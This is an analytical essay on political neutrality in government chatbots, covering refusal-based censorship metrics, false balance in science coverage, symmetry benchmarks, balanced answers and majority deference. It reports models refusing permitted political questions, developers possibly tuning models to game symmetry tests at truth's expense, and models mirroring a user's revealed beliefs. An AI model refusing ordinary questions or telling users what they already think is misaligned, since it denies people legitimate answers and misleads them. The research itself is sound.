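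Individual cases fit the pattern too. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites DeepSeek's refusal to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwanese independence. Yadav and colleagues show Qwen 2.5 refusing a question that is sensitive in China while answering one that is sensitive in France. On Anthropic's test of American politics, Qwen3-14B, a later model from the same company, refused only 4 percent of requests even before its consistency training. These models avoid particular subjects, but their developers have not made them avoid politics in general.

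Separating political avoidance from ordinary safety is difficult when a question is both political and inflammatory. Yadav and colleagues have a neat way of doing it. They take a sensitive prompt, extract its topics and ask the model only whether it can answer questions about them. A refusal of that harmless question can hardly be a safety measure, so they count it as censorship. They then calculate

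S = 1 − R_c / R_r,

where R_r is the refusal rate for the original prompts and R_c is the rate for the harmless versions. If a model refused 40 percent of the originals and 10 percent of the harmless versions, S would be 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the refusals disappeared along with the provocative wording. They tested seven models, most of them from American or European developers, and concluded that most performed some form of censorship. The method covers only explicit refusals. It leaves out softer kinds, such as omission and selective framing.

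The Chinese standard is an avoidance rule, not a neutrality rule. A neutral avoidance rule would keep a model out of a dispute whichever side the user took. The Chinese list targets content that threatens the state but leaves a model free to praise the state's institutions. Providers must also test their models' answers, and at least 90 percent of those sampled must be free of the listed risks. A model that set out the best case for and against Taiwanese independence would satisfy a balance rule but fail the Chinese standard.

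Mitra and colleagues cite the Chinese document and Executive Order 14319 as examples of governments imposing an ideology on AI. Both governments do name ideas they dislike, and the American order's treatment of DEI is open to that criticism. But the comparison overstates how similar the two are on refusals. The order gives suppliers no list of questions to refuse, and one of the problems it cites is a model that refused selectively.

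A democratic government could sensibly borrow only one part of the Chinese approach, the cap on unnecessary refusals. An agency could require a chatbot to refuse no more than 5 percent of ordinary questions about the agency's work, including politically awkward ones. The agency would also need to score answers for substance, because a model can stay under any cap on refusals by giving generic summaries.

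## False balance: equal treatment of unequal evidence

A chatbot that is not allowed to refuse can still give each side a paragraph of the same length to please everyone. That is often the fairest way to answer a question of value, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage, but on a question of fact it can be false balance: giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is clearly unequal. Newspapers and broadcasters made this mistake for years, mostly while trying to be fair. Experiments suggest that false balance misleads readers even when they can see the correct figures.

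### Where the line falls

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is an easy case. In 2019 Danish researchers found that, among 657,461 children, those who had received the vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not. Other large studies have had similar results. If a health department's chatbot told a parent that some doctors see a link and others don't, the statement would be literally true but would still mislead the parent.

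The result of the 2020 US presidential election is just as settled. Joe Biden won 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232, Georgia recounted about five million ballots by hand and got the same winner, and courts rejected nearly all of the more than sixty lawsuits challenging the result. A chatbot ought to give both sides of the argument over whether states were right to expand postal voting during the pandemic, but it can do so without suggesting that there is doubt about who won.

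The main dispute over abortion is about values. No study can show whether a fetus has a right to life or how to weigh that right against a woman's control of her body, so it is fair to treat both positions with equal care. But campaigners on each side also make factual claims. Opponents have said that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer, but a 2004 analysis of 53 studies found that it does not. Supporters have said that illegal abortions killed thousands of American women a year just before *Roe v. Wade*, but the official count for 1972 was 39. A fair answer gives the strongest moral case for each side and leaves out or corrects the bad statistics.

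The effect of minimum wages on jobs is the hardest of the four examples because it is a factual question with mixed evidence. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used a poll of leading American economists on whether raising the federal minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some 38 percent agreed, 36 percent disagreed and 27 percent were uncertain. Giving both views similar space is accurate here because the experts are divided. But the poll didn't specify the size of the increase, and a chatbot that treated every prediction about every possible increase this way would soon give wild estimates the same weight as serious ones.

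Each of these topics mixes facts and values (even vaccines do, when someone asks whether schools should require them). A supplier therefore can't prevent false balance by listing the topics on which the model should give both sides, because the model has to treat factual and value questions differently within the same answer.

### Balance as a habit

American newspapers fell into false balance on climate change without legal pressure, since the Fairness Doctrine never applied to print. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 stories and sampled roughly every sixth, for a total of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

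About 53 percent of the 340 articles gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 percent mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Six percent stressed doubts about the human contribution, and another six percent presented only the case for it.

In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasised human causes of climate change, but balanced articles became the norm from 1990, even though the evidence was getting stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this to politics, and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources for reporters. In 1998 the press obtained a plan drafted by industry opponents of climate policy. It proposed a media budget of $600,000 and would have measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions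 about climate science. If reporters give equal space to both sides of any dispute, anyone with enough money to fund a dispute can get half the coverage.

The 53 percent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, thought temperature records were unlikely to show the enhanced greenhouse effect clearly for a decade or more. An article from that year that reported doubt about the cause of warming may therefore have been accurate. By 1995 the panel saw a discernible human influence on climate, so the criticism fits the later articles better.

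The study's second measure, which covered what governments should do, has a more serious flaw. Of 367 relevant articles, 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent responses, or to voluntary and mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the finding about the science, objects that this confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. The objection is right, because climate scientists know far more than most people about what causes warming but have no special authority over how much a country should pay now to reduce harm later. Training a model on the study's definition of bias would stop it from giving a fair account of the case against mandatory emissions cuts, and conservatives would have good reason to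 complain.

Newspapers corrected themselves after about fifteen years. According to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, a later study by Max Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers were no longer significantly out of line with the scientific consensus. Reporters had often used balance as a substitute for checking who was right because they lacked the time or training. This reason applies less to a language model, whose training data usually include the research itself. But a supplier that worries about looking partisan has a motive for false balance much closer to an editor's.

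### Correcting the habit at the BBC

British broadcasters work under an impartiality rule, and an overly rigid reading of it at the BBC made false balance worse. In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to examine its science programmes. The BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) also drew on researchers at Imperial College London, who analysed output from the summers of 2009 and 2010 and found no significant factual errors. Jones was generally complimentary too, but his main complaint was about the weight programmes gave to each side, a problem that checking individual sentences for accuracy will usually miss.

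Jones parodied false balance in an imaginary news item in which a mathematician discovers that two and two make four, a campaigner insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is something like 4.5. In one of his real examples, from June 2010, the radio programme *Today* followed a report on genetically modified potatoes with a studio interview in which a campaigner made a string of inaccurate statements. The campaigner got more airtime than the scientist or the reporter, neither of whom was there to answer. Jones also cited a survey from the height of the MMR vaccine panic, in which most people thought there must be equal evidence for both sides because the media had given both sides equal time.

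Jones wanted BBC programmes to stop presenting the existence of warming as an open question, but he did not want them to exclude critics of climate policy. He accepted that the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which had cast doubt on man-made warming, should have a voice on what governments ought to do.

Some senior people at the BBC disagreed with him. Helen Boaden, its director of news, thought that science should meet the same criteria as politics or sport, and pointed out that a report on HIV in Africa could properly mention that some local people blamed witchcraft. But a report can mention such a belief without presenting it as a rival explanation. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality for the BBC, made the better point that it should not close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though they need not get equal time. Experts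 are sometimes wrong. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress when two Australian researchers correctly blamed bacteria. A language model runs this risk more than a newsroom does, because its training data stop at a certain date and it may keep reporting a consensus that has since changed. The best protection is to say how strong the evidence is and to mention serious dissent, without having to give it equal space.

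The BBC agreed to appoint a science editor for its news division, hold a twice-yearly forum for its science programme-makers, and offer an online course and two seminars on covering science. PsyPost reports that staff learned in training that including a wide range of views can itself lead to false balance. But *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that in March 2014 Jones accused BBC News of failing to act on his findings. That February, *Today* had paired Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, with the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC later upheld a complaint that the item made their views on the science appear to have equal standing.

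In August 2017, *Today* invited Lawson back, this time alone, to discuss the economics of renewable energy after Al Gore had promoted a new climate film on the programme. Ofcom (2018), the British communications regulator, ruled on each of his claims separately. It accepted his statements that England had some of the highest energy costs in the world and that Britain taxed fossil fuels while subsidising renewables. The BBC had shown that the data on energy costs left room for argument, and its environment analyst had concluded that Lawson was right about subsidies in Britain and Gore was right about subsidies worldwide.

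Lawson had also said that all the experts, including the IPCC, agreed there had been no increase in extreme weather, and that average global temperature had slightly fallen over the past ten years. Both statements were wrong. The presenter called the temperature claim "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power. Ofcom found that the programme had breached the due accuracy requirement because nobody corrected Lawson during the broadcast and the introduction had not made clear that his view went against the weight of scientific opinion. It did not object to the BBC inviting him. BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards* reports that this was Ofcom's first finding against the BBC since it began regulating the corporation in 2017.

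Ofcom's method would suit a chatbot contract rather well. An agency could divide an answer into claims, check the factual ones against the evidence, and leave arguments about policy alone. The standard should probably be stricter for a model than for a presenter. The BBC could reasonably say that it didn't control what a live guest would say. But a chatbot writes both sides of its answer, so a false claim in the "critics say" paragraph is the supplier's responsibility.

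### What readers infer from two opposing experts

The survey Jones cited shows that people connected equal time with equal evidence, but it can't show that the coverage caused the belief. Koehler describes earlier experiments that come closer to showing this. Participants who read a balanced newspaper article on vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement and less certainty among experts than those whose article gave only the dominant view. But they had no other information, so it was natural to rely on the article. Koehler wanted to know whether the effect persists when readers also know exactly how many experts are on each side.

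In his experiment on economics, 393 Americans recruited online each saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

| Statement shown | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
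| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt low-skilled workers' chances of finding a job | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Participants then rated how much the economists agreed. They also estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and how many of another 20 would agree with the statement. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who had read the paired comments perceived clearly less agreement than those who had seen only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, the comments made little difference.

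This supports letting the state of the evidence decide when to treat both sides equally. Showing two opposing comments did little harm where economists were split, but it distorted participants' perception of expert opinion where economists were nearly unanimous, even though the correct percentages were on the same screen. The order of the comments also had a small effect. Participants rated the agreement as a better basis for policy when the supporting comment came first (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when it came second (2.87). A chatbot that always presents the same party's case first might therefore favor that party even if none of its sentences are biased.

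Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw counts of good, mixed and bad reviews for ten unnamed films, five that critics had loved and five they had been lukewarm about, and estimated each film's overall score. Adding excerpts from the best and the worst review made it harder to tell the two groups apart. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it.

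These effects are modest and concern people's impressions of expert opinion, not their own beliefs. Koehler also avoided subjects that participants were likely to feel strongly about. Someone with firm views on climate change might dismiss the lone dissenter more easily, or welcome the dissenter as proof that the matter is open.

Stating the consensus plainly seems to help. In later experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed how widely experts agree. Koehler also suggests testing whether showing comments in proportion to expert opinion would reduce the distortion. With a split of 93 to 2, a chatbot following that rule could mention the dissent in a clause rather than give it a paragraph.

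### Can a truthful model pass a test of symmetry?

The two federal principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, usually point the same way. They can conflict when the evidence favours one party's version of the facts. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A truthful model states well-supported facts plainly and corrects claims that contradict them.
2. Supporters of one party deny some of those facts much more often than supporters of the other.
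3. A test of symmetry counts it as bias if a model corrects or qualifies one party's claims more than the other's.
4. Therefore a truthful model can fail a test of symmetry, and its developer can raise the score by making it less truthful.

The first premise adds little to the order's own truth-seeking principle. The second is clearly true of particular facts. In a 2023 CNN poll, 69 percent of Republicans said that Biden had not legitimately won enough votes to become president. Democrats have false beliefs too. In a 2018 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, about two-thirds of them said that Russia had tampered with vote tallies to get Trump elected, but there is no evidence that it did. A tester could pair these two claims, and a truthful model would pass by correcting both.

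Good pairs won't always remove the problem, because false claims may be more common on one side. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag about 4.4 times as often as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites. A platform applying one standard to everyone would therefore have suspended more conservatives. The study covers one platform and one election, and the pattern could differ or reverse elsewhere.

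A little arithmetic shows how this would affect a model. Suppose a test contains 100 popular claims from each side, of which 30 on one side and 20 on the other are false. A model that corrects every false claim and no true ones has a gap of

30 − 20 = 10 corrections.

To bring the gap to zero, a developer could train the model to let ten false claims pass on one side, or to dispute ten true ones on the other. Either change would improve the score and make the model worse. (These numbers are invented, and any imbalance would do.)

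So the argument depends on the third premise, which in turn depends on the test. Most paired-prompt tests compare how well a model makes each side's case and don't count corrections. But making a case can also require facts. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the models may have repeated what campaigns and their supporters had written. Whatever the cause, a grader who compares how persuasive two essays are without checking their facts could call the pair even-handed when one essay is persuasive because of false claims.

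The order does not require a model to correct both parties equally often, and it lists truth-seeking first. A supplier whose model corrected false claims about the 2020 election would therefore have a good legal argument. The supplier might not feel safe relying on it, since the government can choose its own benchmarks and the president who signed the order disputes that election's result.

### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

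If a truthful model had to lean left on everything, truthfulness and viewpoint neutrality would conflict over much more than a few disputed facts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found some early support for this idea in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, only to prefer true statements to false ones. The training statements came mainly from science questions, encyclopedia facts and everyday knowledge. The reward models then scored more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic.

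The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. This lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences showed a similar lean, and the lean was stronger in larger models.

This finding doesn't show that the truth leans left. A language model wrote the political statements, and it may have given the left better arguments or wording that sounded more factual. Many of the statements also expressed values, so they were neither true nor false. The reward models may have learned to favour a writing style that is common both in textbooks and on the left. The models were also small and are now very old by the standards of the field.

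Later work also suggests that truthfulness explains at most part of the lean. In 2026 Stray and colleagues found that the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives on questions chosen because they depend on values. A developer can't defend a lean on the death penalty by saying that the model is just reporting facts. The consistency-training experiment, which rewarded balance and substance together, moved a small model's policy choices closer to the centre and made its answers more helpful, so developers can remove at least some of the lean without making the model vaguer.

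The usual reply to the argument is that agencies should use symmetry tests only for questions of value, and check factual answers against the evidence. This mostly works, because the third premise is then false for claims about vaccines or vote counts, and the symmetry tests still detect a model that writes a persuasive case for one side of the abortion debate and a weak one for the other.

Testers still have to sort the questions, and mistakes in either direction distort the results. A truthful model loses marks if a tester files "Who won the 2020 election?" under contested values. A one-sided model passes if a tester files "Should the government cut emissions?" under science, as Boykoff and Boykoff in effect did. Questions such as "Does a higher minimum wage hurt workers?" belong under both headings, so testers would do better to sort the claims within an answer, as Ofcom did with Lawson's.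 Suppliers also need to know the sorting rules in advance, because a supplier that must guess how an agency will classify a question has a reason to hedge on facts as well.

### When both sides approve

Stray and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on what balance can achieve for questions of value. They collected 200 prompts on 20 American controversies, adapted from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to heated. Five leading models answered each prompt in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The resulting data set, PARETO, contains the judgments of 7,434 Americans, who each stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each without knowing which model had written it.

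The study defines a neutral answer by how people on opposing sides receive it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of an answer y from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|.

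Under the standard that Stray and colleagues call "maximum equal approval", an answer is neutral only if both camps approve of it equally and no other answer would please both more. A refusal that annoyed both camps equally would meet the first condition but could fail the second. A paired-prompt test that checks only for differences would not rule out such a refusal.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it was the most neutral |
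|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's default answers almost equally on average, but both preferred the balanced answers, which reached the frontier on 85 percent of issues, compared with only 5 percent for Grok. Grok's small average gap also hides differences between issues, since liberals approved more of its answers on abortion and conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation. The typical approval score for the balanced answer was slightly below 0.75, which corresponds to "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

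Balanced answers lowered approval surprisingly little. People rated an answer that took their own side at about 0.75, and the balanced one about 0.06 lower. When they were asked whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2 percent or less. Approval fell further in some groups, by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

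Only about 4 percent of the ratings for balanced answers were very low, compared with 7 percent for default answers and 14 percent for one-sided ones. People who disliked the balanced answers complained about poor clarity and what they saw as false both-sidesism more often than critics of the default answers did. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But whether public money should pay for private schooling is a question of value, so this was not false balance in the sense used here. An agency that receives such a complaint needs to check whether the dispute is factual before it asks a supplier to change anything.

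The results are encouraging for a neutrality mandate limited to questions of values. A supplier can present both sides without driving away partisans, at least in a single exchange. But the participants judged answers to other people's questions, and people asking their own might be less patient. Participants may also have approved of answers without learning from them. One praised Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage for raising a harm they had not considered ("It can hurt people as well"), but the study did not measure how often that happened.

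The study didn't cover purely factual disputes, so it can't show how equal approval would work on them. Stray and colleagues expect the method to push models towards accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave this for future research. That seems doubtful when many people hold the false belief, because they would mark down an answer that plainly says vaccines don't cause autism, everyone else would mark down one that says they do, and a vague answer in between might get the most equal approval. The researchers also suggest choosing which positions to include by how many people hold them, not by how plausible they are, which would give the supposed link between vaccines and autism its own paragraph. The closing sentence about reasonable disagreement is accurate after two paragraphs on whether abortion should be legal, but it would be false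 after two on whether vaccines cause autism.

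## Deference to majority or official opinion

Neither Executive Order 14319 nor GSA's clause specifies the reference point for a balanced answer, so a supplier has to choose one. There are at least five candidates, and they can lead to very different answers. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked both Americans and language models whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights.

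| Reference point | The "neutral" answer it gives |
|---|---|
| The majority's view | Gun laws should be stricter, as about 61 percent of the study's participants thought |
| The midpoint between the parties | Modest new checks on buyers, like those Congress passed with votes from both parties in 2022 |
| Expert consensus | Safe-storage laws reduce suicides and accidental shootings among young people, but evidence on many other measures is weak |
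| The range of reasonable views | All six viewpoints that the researchers found among participants, with the reasons for each |
| The government's position | Protect gun rights (since February 2025), or treat gun violence as a public health crisis (in mid-2024) |

One response to a neutrality mandate is to have the model defer to majority opinion, treating the most widely held view as the neutral or correct one. An agency can easily check the model's answers against a poll, but a citizen who asks what to think about gun control learns only what other people think.

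A party can move the midpoint between its position and its rival's by becoming more extreme. If the parties stand at 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, the midpoint is 5. If the second party moves to 9, the midpoint becomes 6, even though the evidence is the same and no voter has changed their mind. Expert consensus can't settle how much freedom gun owners should give up. The government's position reversed within a year because of an election.

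A chatbot can combine these approaches. It can use expert evidence for the factual part of a question and the range of views for the part about values, and it can report polls, party platforms and official policy as facts about who believes what. It becomes a problem when the chatbot presents a poll result, a platform or a policy as the answer.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to handle disagreement without settling on a single opinion. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. A "steerably pluralistic" model adopts whichever perspective someone requests.

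Matching the distribution of opinion would be a strange policy for a government chatbot. If a thousand citizens asked about gun control, roughly 610 would hear that the laws should be stricter and the rest would hear something else. The chatbot would look balanced only to someone who read all thousand replies. Matching the distribution is useful for simulating a survey, but Sorensen and colleagues think it may be undesirable in controlled settings such as customer support. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

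Post-training seems to push models away from this kind of pluralism anyway. The researchers compared models' answers to opinion surveys before and after post-training, using a distance that is zero when a model's answers match the population's. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and it also rose for nearly every other model they tested. These models are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

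Steerable pluralism is useful to an agency speechwriter who wants the best case against a $15 minimum wage, and the order allows it through an exception for judgments that a user requests. But someone still has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and a model given a broad label such as "conservative" can produce a caricature.

For a citizen's question about values, presenting the range of reasonable views is the best of the three approaches, but it is hard to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition lets in popular falsehoods, and they acknowledge that defining the range badly can lead to false balance. They suggest that a model state how much support each answer has.

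Their definition of a "correct" answer has a similar weakness, because it covers any answer that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. In 1958, only 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. The phrase "across various backgrounds" might have kept the majority's view from counting as correct, but a supplier that overlooked the phrase would have trained a model to state a prejudice as fact.

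A mandate that required pluralism would therefore have to state which form. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a developer should specify whose judgments define success: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

### Measuring which views a model covers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the first form of pluralism into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply "covers" a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented".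 The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found,

and a model's overall score is the average across questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. Suppose a reply on gun control satisfies only the 61 percent who want stricter laws and a group of about 5 percent with a mixed position. It covers two of the six viewpoints, so it scores 0.33, but the weighted score is 0.66.

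| | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering just one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52, if it is the largest |
| Pooling the eight models' replies | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The middle row offers a rough test of majority deference. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52. Of the eight models, which developers released in 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower and DeepSeek V3 scored higher. So these models were not simply repeating the majority's opinion. On a question about carbon emissions, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who favoured regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority who worried about the economy.

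The test is a little unfair to the models. As Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, people in a large group may disagree about whether a reply represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

The researchers also compared coverage with a separate study in which people judged how slanted the same models seemed. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison includes only seven models and 15 questions, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Still, a bland centrist reply could plausibly seem neutral while leaving out most of the views people hold. If so, an agency that tests only for slant may choose a model that leaves out minority views.

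Coverage should not be the only target either. Stray and colleagues, whose own standard is equal approval from both sides, point out that a coverage score can only rise as a model adds perspectives, even if the reply becomes tiresome to read or loses one group's approval by including another's view. A reply on gun control could probably present six perspectives without becoming tiresome, but not fifteen.

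### When common opinions crowd out rare ones

Models favor common opinions more clearly when they describe what groups of people think. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models playing members of a demographic group consistently overestimate how common the group's main opinion is, which shrinks or erases minority views within the group. Models also sometimes misidentify the main opinion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including the recent GPT-6-sol, answered eight survey questions as 640 invented people. Across 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the best model got the direction of the difference right in 51 and the worst in 29.

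These experiments show that an agency should not use a model's estimate of public opinion to set the balance of a reply. They tested imitation, so they don't show that a model would favour the majority when answering a citizen directly.

Summarising opinions is closer to government work. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarised 1,000 opinions on a policy question. Every model represented participants who thought their view differed from that of most Americans less well than it represented everyone else. The researchers attributed this to the scarcity of minority responses, at least on tariffs.

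A model that defers to majority opinion could drop rare comments when a US agency uses it to summarise public comments on a proposed regulation. The law requires agencies to respond to significant comments however few people make them, because one engineer may have noticed a flaw that ten thousand people who sent form letters missed. An agency that relied on a summary without those comments could lose in court.

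A model may also defer to the person it is talking to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. A gun owner and a gun control campaigner could then each conclude that the government's chatbot agrees with them.

### The same question in another language

*Clash of Languages* shows that a model's position depends partly on the language of the prompt, although all of these tests rely on the model having one typical position. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages for a position, against it and in response to a neutral request. The researchers trained a statistical classifier to tell the two sides apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. The result, which they call the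 "neutral point", is measured against the model's own account of each side, so it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of the political centre.

Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26 percent and choice of model for 12 percent. An agency worried about neutrality might therefore gain more by checking its chatbot in Spanish than by switching suppliers. The pattern was similar across models but varied by topic, so no language was uniformly more conservative than another. Language mattered most on democracy and gender and least on renewable energy.

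These percentages are shares of the systematic variation, which was only 12 percent of the total. The other 88 percent came from differences between passages on the same topic in the same language, mostly because of the prompt's wording. Language therefore explains about 7 percent of all the variation. A resident's choice of words matters much more than whether those words are English or Greek, and asking each question once reveals little about a model's disposition.

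Translation might explain part of the effect. The study used one set of translated phrases, and swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. So the language effect is probably real, though a second translation would strengthen the evidence.

The researchers found that the shifts matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. This weakens the case for defending them as respect for local opinion, such as what Thai or Arabic speakers tend to believe. Even if the shifts did match local opinion, a resident who writes to an American agency in Vietnamese is asking about the same law as a neighbour who writes in English, and should get the same account of it.

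### Same-sex marriage in 1996 and 2025

Majority opinion can also reverse over time, as American opinion on same-sex marriage has. In 1996, 27 percent of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognise such marriages and 68 percent said that it should not. Support first passed half in 2011. By May 2025 it was 68 percent, and about three in ten were opposed.

| Reference point | 1996 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
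| The majority's view | Against | For |
| The midpoint between the parties | Against, since both main presidential candidates were opposed | Closer to acceptance, though Republican voters are divided |
| Expert evidence on children of same-sex couples | Small early studies had found no harm | Much more research has found no harm |
| The range of reasonable views | Both sides, with reasons | Both sides, with reasons |
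| The government's position | Against: federal law defined marriage as between a man and a woman | For: federal law recognises same-sex marriages |

A chatbot whose answers followed the majority, the parties or the government would have told a gay couple in 1996 that opposing same-sex marriage was the neutral position, and would tell a religious conservative today that supporting it is the neutral position. Neither answer is neutral, and the best moral arguments on each side were available at both times. The writer Andrew Sullivan, for example, made a conservative case for same-sex marriage in a national magazine in 1989.

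So the neutral answer to the value question did not change, though several related facts did. A good answer today would report a different law, more research and different poll results. It would still explain why some people think marriage is by nature a union of a man and a woman, and why others think excluding same-sex couples is unjust.

It is harder to decide how much space to give each side. If a 300-word answer in 1996 had divided its space by public support, the case for same-sex marriage would have had about 80 words. Supporters needed more room than that because they had to explain an unfamiliar idea, while opponents could rely on what most readers already believed. Such an answer would have denied supporters a fair hearing and kept everyone else from considering an argument that later persuaded much of the country. John Stuart Mill thought that if either of two opinions deserves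 special encouragement, it is the one in the minority at the time. A widely used chatbot that favored majority opinions could help keep them popular, which would make its next poll-based answer even more lopsided.

### The case for proportional weight

Still, there are good reasons to give views space in proportion to their support. If a chatbot gave all six viewpoints on gun control the same space, a reader could conclude that the position held by 5 percent was as common as the one held by 61 percent. Any small group could also demand space for its view. Proportional weight also keeps answers short, since a model can leave out views that hardly anyone holds.

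Under Wikipedia's "due weight" rule, editors cover viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. They usually omit the views of tiny minorities, so the article on the Earth doesn't present a flat Earth as a rival theory.

Editors applying this rule look at published sources and disregard how many members of the public hold a view, so the rule differs from deference to the majority. The belief that vaccines cause autism gets little weight despite its popularity because it has no scientific support. In 1996, the rule would probably have given supporters of same-sex marriage more than 27 percent of the space, because lawyers and philosophers were already publishing serious arguments for it.

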